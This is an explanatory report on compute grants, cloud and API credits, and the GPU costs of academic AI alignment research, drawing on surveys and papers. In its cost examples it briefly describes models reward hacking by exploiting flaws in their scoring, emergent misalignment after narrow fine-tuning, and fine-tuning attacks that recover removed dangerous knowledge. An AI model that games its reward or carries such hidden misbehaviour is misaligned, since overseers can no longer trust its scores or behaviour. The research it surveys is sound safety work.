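# Compute grants and cloud credits for academic alignment research

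## What is a compute grant, and why do alignment researchers need compute?

A compute grant gives a researcher computing power in the form of credits, time on a shared machine, or money to spend on computing. In AI, "compute" means the processing power needed to train, run or study a model. Governments, foundations, cloud companies and AI developers all award these grants, and some go to AI alignment researchers.

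Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and to keep them under human control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines the field in roughly this way and adds that methods good enough for today's models may fail on more capable ones. Much of the work happens inside the companies that build the leading models, but university groups, nonprofits and individuals on personal grants also do it. The institute, a government body, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in one funding round. The winners included professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

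Some of this research needs hardly any compute. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, two of the winners, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They can presumably do much of this on paper. Compute grants are meant for projects like that of Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They can only find out whether it works by training models with it, at a scale large enough for the results to be meaningful.

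### GPU-hours and memory

Most of this work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time, and neural networks require the same. Researchers measure GPU use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours. The unit is rough because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one.

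How many GPU-hours a project needs depends mostly on whether the researcher is pretraining a model, fine-tuning it, or running inference. Pretraining usually needs the most GPU-hours. It uses an enormous body of text or images to repeatedly adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how the model responds. For the leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, in far fewer steps. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question.

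Running a trained model once, known as inference, is cheap. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) estimated that a published paper on anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of compute, while training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. The estimate predates reasoning models, which use more compute per question because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Inference for a study like this still costs less than training the model, but it is no longer always cheap.

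GPU-hours don't measure memory, though, and memory is often the limit for a small laboratory. To run a model at full speed, a GPU needs the parameters in its own memory, and each parameter takes two bytes in the usual number format. A model with 14 billion parameters occupies about 28 gigabytes, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), and fits easily on one A100, a common research GPU with up to 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, has 284 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, so it needs 568 gigabytes, or eight such cards. It uses only 13 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text, which makes it fast, but all 284 billion have to be in memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill seventy cards in the two-byte format. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* gives these memory requirements as the reason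 it will be expensive to run. Storing each parameter in four bits would reduce the number of cards to eighteen, with some loss of precision.

Training needs more room than running. For a model with N parameters, *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) breaks down the bytes like this:

memory ≈ 2N (parameters) + 2N (gradients) + 4N (precise copy) + 8N (optimiser averages) + activations

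The gradients record which way each parameter should move at the current step. The optimiser, usually an algorithm called Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the more precise copy of the parameters prevents tiny changes from being lost to rounding. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass between the network's layers as it handles its input. Without them, the total is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the memory needed to load the model.

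Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FlashOptim*, count slightly differently but arrive at the same 16 bytes. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, memory use peaked at 188 gigabytes. That takes three A100s, although the model itself fits on one. Their software cut the peak by about a third with no measurable loss of quality, so better methods can reduce the hardware needed. Freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones also saves a lot of memory, but Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues warn that it changes how the training behaves. That may not matter to someone who only wants a useful model, but a safety researcher who wants to know what ordinary fine-tuning does to a model can't simply use this method instead.

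A figure in GPU-hours can be misleading. One GPU running for a thousand hours and a hundred GPUs running for ten hours both come to 1,000 GPU-hours, but only the hundred GPUs can load Kimi K3.

### Open weights and API access

Whether a researcher needs GPUs depends on how the developer has released the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run, inspect and alter them. Other models stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders reach them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program send text and get text back. The developer supplies the hardware, so the researcher can work from a laptop.

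*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or the ability to fine-tune it on one's own data. With white-box access, a researcher can read and change the model's activations and retrain it towards any objective. Downloading an open-weight model gives white-box access. An ordinary API gives black-box access and sometimes a little more. Microsoft's cloud, for example, has offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that any deeper access is at the developer's discretion.

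Whether a closed model is good enough depends on the research question. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider a closed model adequate for showing that a behaviour can happen at all. Measuring how often it happens is harder, because the model may change. They cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both versions of GPT-3.5 have since been withdrawn, so nobody can repeat that half of the test. Commercial products also add hidden instructions and filters, so a refusal might come from the model or from one of these additions. Closed models are no use for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Even open weights are only sometimes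 enough, because some questions also require the training data or code.

One objection to relying on open-weight models for safety research is that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This gap matters because worry about the most powerful systems is a large part of why people study model internals, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that outsiders often can't examine the internals of the models that prompt this worry.

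The other objection is that researchers who download an open-weight model must still find hardware to run it. In a report for the US National Science Foundation, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, Gil and Jha (2024) write that work that needs only an API, such as new ways of prompting, dominates the academic literature because researchers lack compute. This is the impression of researchers at one workshop, who give no count, but it fits the arithmetic above.

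### From a question to a machine

A doctoral student might notice that chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user insists it is wrong, and want to know whether the model still represents the correct answer internally when it changes its answer.

She first runs a few thousand arguments with a commercial model through an API and finds that it often gives in. This establishes the behaviour but not what the model retains, because the API returns only text. So she downloads an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, runs it on one of her lab's GPUs, and records its activations while it argues. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone whether the original answer was right. Suppose the probe works, even in the conversations where the model gave in.

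Her supervisor reasonably asks whether the same is true of a larger model, since a quirk of one small model is a weak finding. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need eight cards at once, and the laboratory has four. That is about as many as a typical academic could use at one time, according to a 2024 survey cited by *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

She also wants to fine-tune the small model to keep its answer when challenged, and to see whether the training changes what it retains or only what it says. By the 16-byte rule, this takes 224 gigabytes plus activations, so she will probably need all four cards. One run would prove little, so she needs to repeat it from different random starting points and fine-tune a comparison model on unrelated text. The other students in her group want the cards too.

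By now she needs many GPUs together for a short time and, separately, a few GPUs for weeks. However many GPUs she gets, she still won't be able to see the activations of the commercial model she started with.

### Four forms of support

Help could reach her as cloud credits, API credits, an allocation or cash. They differ in how much control the researcher gets.

| Form | Who owns the machine | Who sets the price | Who can end the support |
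|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, or a funder that passes the credits on; unspent credits normally expire |
| API credits | The model's developer, or a company that hosts the model | The developer or host, usually by the amount of text | The developer or host, which can also retire the model |
| Allocation on a shared machine | The operator, or a company that rents the machine to the operator | Often nobody: the operator rations time by rules and a queue | The operator |
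| Cash reserved for compute | Whichever company the researcher rents from, or the university if it buys | Competing sellers | The funder, until it has paid out |

Cloud credits are a prepaid balance that the researcher can spend with only one cloud company. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, the fund behind the 60 awards above, it announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Such credits would suit the student's eight-card experiment, since she could rent the cards for an afternoon.

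API credits pay for requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. They would let her run many more arguments with the commercial model but would not help with the probe. The UK AI Security Institute's page on *The Alignment Project* also lists API credits. The donor may be the company whose models the researcher is studying. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund's compute came from AWS and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

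An allocation is a share of time on a machine that many people use. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a cluster for safety research. Under its *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, staff approve each project in advance. Researchers with full project access have no cap on GPU-hours, but they must report their progress at set review points to keep that access, and anyone who strays from the approved topic risks suspension. No job may run longer than 48 hours without special permission, and the scheduling software puts jobs that need many GPUs lower in the queue. The fine-tuning runs would fit these rules better than the large model would. The whole cluster has 80 A100s, and Kimi K3 in its two-byte format would take up nearly all of them. The center controls access to the cluster, but it depends on Oracle's cloud business for the servers that hold the GPUs, according to its *CAIS Compute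 Cluster* documentation.

Cash gives the researcher the most freedom. The Alignment Project's grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and could cover staff as well as computing, so applicants could budget for compute. With cash, the student could compare sellers or switch partway through, and if the funder allowed it, her university could buy GPUs that would still be usable after the grant ended. But she would have to handle the purchasing and run whatever she bought.

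The case for all four forms rests on two claims. The first is that a shortage of compute holds back independent safety research. The Center for AI Safety says that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work because running large models is so expensive. That would be an exaggeration if these researchers mostly lack staff, time or access to closed models. The second claim is that grants relieve the shortage without making researchers too dependent on whoever supplies the machines. Gil and Jha describe academics who already rely on the goodwill of companies for cloud time and models, and whose research agendas drift towards whatever the available resources can support. Compute might well be the bottleneck, but credits from a company with its own interest in the results could still be a poor way to provide it.

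## How much compute do academics have, and do they say it limits them?

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, and in one survey more than half of respondents had recently been unable to run experiments that mattered to a project because they lacked compute. It is less clear how this shortage compares with others that academics face. In a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), respondents blamed a lack of people or data more often than a lack of compute.

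### How many GPUs researchers have

The figure of four GPUs comes from *$100K or 100 Days* by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, over three weeks in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time on one experiment. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four consumer GPUs of 24 gigabytes each.

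Of these respondents, 85% had no money for cloud computing and relied on machines that their institutions owned, which tends to be cheaper. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. But users of shared machines have to queue. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another complained of much longer waits before deadlines. And 41% could not spread a job over several machines in their cluster, so the largest model they could load depended on the GPUs in a single machine.

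Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three or less out of five. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most academics are dissatisfied, which slightly overstates the result, since three is the midpoint. They also recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and people who are unhappy with their GPUs have more reason to answer such a survey.

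Still, a much larger sample gives the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on hardware details from papers about foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Eight leading conferences accepted these papers between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used a very large number.

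Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors and found that papers often understate how many GPUs the research used. For 140 papers, they could compare the published number with the one the author gave in the survey. The author's number was higher in 46% of cases and lower in 15%. Respondents' comments suggest that the extra GPUs were often used for experiments left out of the final paper. A funder who based grant sizes on published papers would therefore often give too little.

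Academics have better hardware than they used to. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. About 5,400 gave both the type and the number of GPUs. The median paper's largest set-up had a peak speed of about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is almost exactly the theoretical peak of four A100s. The increase came partly from newer chips and partly from using more of them, though even in 2025 only 12% of the papers used nine or more. These figures include papers from companies, which had more hardware than universities, so the academic median is probably lower.

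Medians also don't show how unequal access is. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of NLP researchers, who were contacted through the field's main professional association and Twitter. Of the 312 people who replied, 229 said how many GPUs they had, and 62% of those had fewer than eight. Fifteen people (6.6%) had more than 100 each, including one with 3,000, and together they held about 86% of all the GPUs reported.

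Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between industry and academia as a whole, but they found big differences within every group. The most extreme cases were at large technology companies.

They also asked respondents whether a lack of compute had stopped them in the past year from running experiments important to one of their projects, and 57% said yes while 36% said no. This is good evidence that shortages are common, at least among people who answer surveys about compute. But the number of GPUs researchers have is a poor predictor of whether they run short. Researchers at small companies reported having some of the fewest GPUs in the survey but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments, presumably because they had picked problems that suited their machines.

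### Who builds the largest models

The gap looks much wider in the training of large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these high-compute models in the early 2010s, but about 10% by the early 2020s.

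The shift from academia to industry has since continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts who built the notable models listed by the research group Epoch AI. Of 95 notable models from 2025, companies built 87 on their own, universities built one, and the two collaborated on five. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that Epoch AI found no notable model from academia in 2024.

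According to the same article, training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 4,000 over five years. The median set-up in the language papers that Chen and colleagues studied became about 14 times faster over five years. To keep pace, researchers with the median set-up would have had to run their experiments for about 300 times as long in 2025 as in 2020. This is only a rough comparison, because the first figure measures training runs and the second measures sets of GPUs.

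Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for signs that the gap changes what academics study. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where such terms became 10% more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.7%, and by 2.8% in language modelling.

This fits the idea that compute costs push academics out of a field, but other causes could also produce the pattern. Companies might enter a field because they see money in it and bring their GPUs with them, which would lower the academic share even if no academics left. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for the divide besides funding. For example, universities rarely employ the engineers who keep large clusters running, and academics may be less interested in small improvements to well-explored methods,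 which are often what a company wants.

The count of notable models is also limited evidence. Epoch AI picks models partly for advancing the state of the art, which favours expensive ones, and most alignment researchers want to study a frontier model, or something close to it, rather than build one.

### Are people and data scarcer than compute?

The CSET survey, published as *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), is the main evidence against treating compute as the bottleneck. Its contact list had about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution, plus about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs at companies. The survey received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2% if everyone on the list was invited. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked in academia.

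Most of the answers came in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

Gelles and colleagues asked several questions about the importance of different resources. In one, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating, and 51% gave it to unique data. These figures are limited evidence about whether compute limits researchers, because hardly anyone would call skill unimportant to their best work, and a resource can be essential without being scarce.

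A closer measure of scarcity is what respondents would spend the money on first if the budget of their current project doubled. About half said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. These answers still depend on the size of the budget. Doubling a modest grant might pay for a postdoctoral researcher but not for enough GPUs to make a new kind of experiment possible. In that case, hiring is the sensible choice even for someone who badly wants compute.

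Gelles and colleagues also asked how often, over the past two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, data or available researchers. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and the differences were statistically significant. Lack of data was also the most common reason for revising a project, but lack of compute and lack of researchers were cited about equally often.

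Compute came behind people and data on most measures, but it still affected most respondents. Insufficient compute had led 76% to revise projects at least sometimes, and only 43% had never rejected a project because of it. Researchers can be short of several things at once, so these results are compatible with the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 57% had been unable to run important experiments.

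In the survey, academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project, although academics more often said that their needs had grown faster than their access. But GPU-hours don't account for the speed of the chips, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware used in papers from NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, and found that teams with industry authors used set-ups five times as powerful as those of other teams.

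Heavy users of compute were the exception to the general pattern. Respondents who had used more GPU-hours worried more about having enough compute in future, and academics at the top of the range worried more than any other group. According to CSET's summary of the survey, heavy users also chose compute more often as their first priority for extra money. Few respondents were at the extremes, so Gelles and colleagues had to merge categories to compare them.

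The importance of this exception depends on how many researchers it now covers. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute held back work on large foundation models but thought this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. Micah Musser, who co-wrote the survey, argued in The Hill that policymakers should respond to the whole field rather than to a few "important but anomalous" language models. That description was fair in 2022, when foundation models were the subject of about 2% of papers at the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues examined, but the share had reached 35% by 2024.

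Not all of those papers need much compute, since many only run a finished model. But if CSET repeated its survey today, far more respondents would be working on the kind of model for which CSET already thought compute was scarce. Concern about staff also persists. Participants at a July 2025 summit of computing researchers worried about both the cost of AI infrastructure and the loss of faculty and PhD students to companies, according to the *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research* (Tadimalla, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The report gives no figures to show which problem was worse.

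### How a shortage can disappear from a survey

Gelles and Kinoshita were surprised by their results because they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, they suggested that academics without much compute had already adapted by settling into areas and projects that needed little, and so had stopped worrying about it.

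This could make a survey misleading. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60 out of 100 researchers would most like to work on large models, but there are only enough GPUs for 20 of them. The other 40 switch to small models and build careers there. Years later, someone asks all 100 whether a lack of compute has recently made them turn down a project.

| Group | Researchers | Say that compute has limited them | Would do different work with more compute |
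|---|---|---|---|
| Work on large models | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Switched to small models years ago | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Always preferred small models | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 57 |

The survey would find that compute limits 19% of researchers, when it really limits 57%. The people who switched can answer honestly and still give the wrong impression, because they no longer consider projects they would have to turn down. The survey would also find that 75% of heavy users complain about compute, against 5% of everyone else, which is an extreme version of what CSET found.

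Suppose instead that all 80 researchers outside the first group had always preferred small models. If four of them complained, the survey results would be the same, but compute would limit only 19% of researchers. More GPUs would change the work of 57 researchers in the first case and 19 in the second, and a funder couldn't tell from the answers which case was true.

So Gelles and Kinoshita's explanation is plausible, and there is some evidence for it, but their survey can't confirm it. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. The demand for compute would be surprising if most researchers had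 all they wanted, but Gelles and colleagues suggest that respondents may have preferred compute because they could use it for almost anything.

Researchers also seem to change what they study when a resource becomes available. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, which saved other groups the cost of training a similar model. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Some of that growth was surely because BERT worked well and was getting a lot of attention.

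Researchers who choose projects that fit their available compute don't necessarily lose much, as the respondent with several lifetimes of projects suggests. Some of the 40 researchers who switched in the example may have ended up doing better work, while others may have given up the question they were best placed to answer. To measure the shortage's effect, we would have to compare the research they did with the research they would have done, and no survey of their current projects can do that.

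Researchers also adapt to shortages other than compute. Someone who can't hire an engineer will choose projects she can program herself, and someone who can't get medical records will work on public data. If choosing projects this way hides some of the need for compute, it probably hides some of the need for people and data too. Correcting for it would raise the estimated need for all three, and it isn't obvious that compute would overtake the others.

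Citation studies are similarly limited, since they can't count the papers that nobody wrote because the experiments were too expensive. But one such study offers decent evidence that researchers can do influential work on modest hardware. Chen and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of the computing capability in their sample but only 27 to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank.

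A better test would be to offer compute to randomly chosen researchers who had not asked for it and see how many changed what they worked on. If most carried on as before, we could accept the CSET results largely as reported. An ordinary grant programme can't settle this, because its applicants have already decided they want compute.

### Do safety researchers differ?

AI safety researchers probably feel the lack of compute more than the average respondent to the CSET survey did, because much of their work now involves large language models. But CSET did not report on them separately, and the more recent evidence about safety researchers is mostly about people rather than compute.

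In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire could take on only a few junior people before supervision suffered, so they looked for candidates who needed almost no supervision.

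The shortage of good candidates is a real constraint, and a compute grant would do little about it. But MATS Research did not measure access to compute, and it describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It mostly interviewed people who lead teams or decide whom to hire, and they would be likely to notice a shortage of good candidates. A doctoral student working alone on four GPUs might have answered differently. MATS Research is also in the business of finding and training such candidates, which affects the questions it asks but doesn't make it wrong about the shortage.

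Compute comes up only in passing, in a suggestion that trainees get access to shared clusters and large codebases. This would let them practise collaborating on large software projects, which safety teams at the leading AI companies expect of new staff.

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 58% of respondents were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. This doesn't show whether compute limits them either, because "resources" could mean salaries, GPUs or time. AAAI treats the answer as support for more funding in general. In its chapter on ethics and safety, which reports this result, AAAI also asks whether academics need much larger compute budgets, but leaves the question open.

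Hao and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence. Their security category, which covers papers on threat detection, adversarial attacks and privacy, overlaps with some safety research. Papers in this category had a lower median number of GPUs than other papers on foundation models, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Such work may need less compute, or the people who do it may have less and plan accordingly, which is the selection problem again.

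Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* gives the average salary of a US computer science professor as $113,000 a year, against $335,000 in total pay for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. It argues that both pay and compute draw researchers into industry. But few academics in the CSET survey thought compute would be a major factor if they left. A university that buys GPUs to keep its safety researchers might therefore still lose them to higher pay.

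Academics can't do some safety work, no matter how much their university spends on compute. For example, the companies that build frontier models have to fit safety measures into their products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, nobody can study this outside those companies. An academic would need access to the companies' systems and staff.

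Compute may also be becoming a tighter constraint relative to people. When CSET ran its survey in 2022, a laboratory that wanted to run more experiments generally needed more people to program them. AI agents now do much of that programming. The organisations that MATS Research spoke to expected to need fewer junior people for such work within two to five years, and more people who can judge which experiments are worth running. If they are right, a good senior researcher will be able to start many more experiments, each of which will need GPUs. Researchers might then run short of compute more often, even if good supervisors remain the field's scarcest resource.

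## Which alignment experiments cost more than a university can usually pay?

Few universities can pay to pretrain a language model of useful size or to fine-tune the largest open-weight models. Most other alignment experiments are cheap to run once but become expensive when researchers repeat them hundreds or thousands of times.

Four GPUs running continuously for a month provide about 2,900 GPU-hours. Only better-equipped academics can keep four GPUs for that long, so a project that needs more than this probably needs outside help.

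### From parameters to GPU-hours

Researchers usually estimate the compute for a training run with this formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

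Dividing the total by the speed of a GPU gives the time. An A100 can in theory do 312 trillion operations per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so a well-tuned run might average 40% of that. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. (Twenty tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of compute.)

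6 × 7 billion × 140 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ operations

5.9 × 10²¹ ÷ (40% of 312 trillion per second) ≈ 47 million seconds ≈ 13,000 GPU-hours

This would take about 136 days on four A100s, or a week on all 80 in the Center for AI Safety's cluster. That covers only one model, and most experiments need at least two, one with the change under study and one without.

The 40% figure is close to what one real project achieved. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of nearly this size on H100s, the generation after the A100. Their GPUs averaged 56% of peak speed, but each token took 8.32 operations per parameter instead of six, mainly because the software saved memory by discarding activations and recalculating them later. Excluding the repeated work, the GPUs ran at about 41% of peak.

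Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that with default settings it took six times as long as the GPUs' peak speed implied. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would take almost eleven months on four A100s. Better settings made training 4.3 times faster on average, so a student with badly tuned code might gain more from a good engineer's help than from a grant that doubled her GPUs.

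Newer chips shorten training, but usually by less than their peak speeds suggest. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second would cut the example to about 4,100 GPU-hours, or 43 days on four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that, with their best settings, training the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on four A100s and 69 days on four H100s. That is a speed-up of 2.5 times, compared with a 3.2-fold difference in peak speed.

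NVIDIA's more recent B200 also has more memory, about 183 gigabytes versus 80 for each of the A100s and H100s in these comparisons. Two B200s could therefore fully fine-tune the doctoral student's 14-billion-parameter model, which would probably have needed all four of her laboratory's cards.

### What different experiments cost

Theoretical work needs almost no compute, and researchers can test some of its ideas in toy environments, such as a small grid or a simulated robot. For example, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a way to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The main experiments took about 20 GPU-days (480 GPU-hours) on consumer graphics cards and one-eighth shares of an H100.

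Prompting a finished model through an API is also cheap if the answers are short. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) checked each model's alignment with eight open-ended questions and collected 30 answers to each. If each answer were 600 tokens long, testing one model would cost about $4 at a hypothetical price of $30 per million tokens. Another model then has to grade the answers, which adds a little to the cost.

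Interpretability experiments on small models need a GPU only briefly. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies models that become less safe when they learn to reason. Training probes and taking other internal measurements on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters took about two GPU-hours in all. Most of the measurements only required running the model once on each of 300 to 600 prompts.

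#### Fine-tuning and repetition

Much recent fine-tuning research is about emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as uneven. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that producing one such model took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU, depending on the model's size. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by training only a small set of added parameters.

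A whole project costs more than its main experiment. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for teaching a model to recognise unsafe prompts. The researchers paid $88.60 to rent consumer GPUs for 109 hours. The training runs in the main experiment took 45 of those hours, and pilots, follow-ups and preparation took the rest.

Repetition can make even very short runs expensive. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the fine-tuning method. Each experiment took just under an hour on one GPU, but the researchers ran about 10,000 of them and estimated the total at 12,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the pretraining example needs. However, a laboratory could run these experiments one at a time on any free GPU,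 so a patient researcher could do without a cluster.

Researchers who can't afford to repeat an experiment have to accept weaker evidence. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained each version of its models with 7 to 20 billion parameters from five random starting points, but trained each version of its 70-billion-parameter models only once, "due to compute constraints". Any difference it found at the larger size could therefore be partly luck.

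#### Interpretability tools for large models

Interpretability research costs more when researchers want a general tool instead of an answer to one question. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a model's activations into many simpler components, which researchers hope to interpret one at a time.

Suppose a laboratory trains an autoencoder with a million components on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, using a billion tokens of text. If the layer has 8,192 activations per token, the autoencoder has about 16 billion parameters. By the same formula, training it takes about 220 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Running the large model to collect the activations takes about 310 more, at two operations per parameter because the model isn't being trained. The stored activations fill 16 terabytes.

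A well-equipped lab could manage that. But a model of this size might have 80 layers, and training autoencoders for all of them would take about 18,000 GPU-hours.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. A run usually costs more than ordinary fine-tuning because the model must write many answers before each small change to its parameters. The model may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking.

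*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is about predicting which flaws a model will exploit when another AI scores its answers. The model wrote 256 answers at each of 300 steps, or nearly 77,000 per run. Even so, a run in the main experiment took about five hours on one GPU, and the whole project took about 242 GPU-hours.

*SimHack* (2026) is also about predicting reward hacking before training starts, but its 325 runs took about 9,000 A100-hours, or 37 times as much. A funder therefore can't predict a project's cost well just from knowing that it is about reward hacking.

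Researchers can also pay a hosted training service to run the GPUs. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used one called Tinker to train and run a model with 30 billion parameters. The 24 reinforcement learning runs and the prompting experiments on that model cost about $4,000 on Tinker.

#### Testing agents

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers have to run each test several times. Each run may also take many steps, so testing can use more compute than training. For agents that use software tools, *EDGEGEN* (2026) reports about 180 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and about 30 GPU-days (720 GPU-hours) of testing, though it isn't a safety paper. Safety tests in which an agent works for hours at a time would presumably cost more.

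#### Pretraining with filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether limiting the dangerous biology in a model's training data would keep the model from learning it. They had to pretrain models for this, because safety training applied to a finished model often leaves the knowledge in place, and an attacker can recover it with a little fine-tuning.

The researchers flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. They showed no measurable loss in other abilities.

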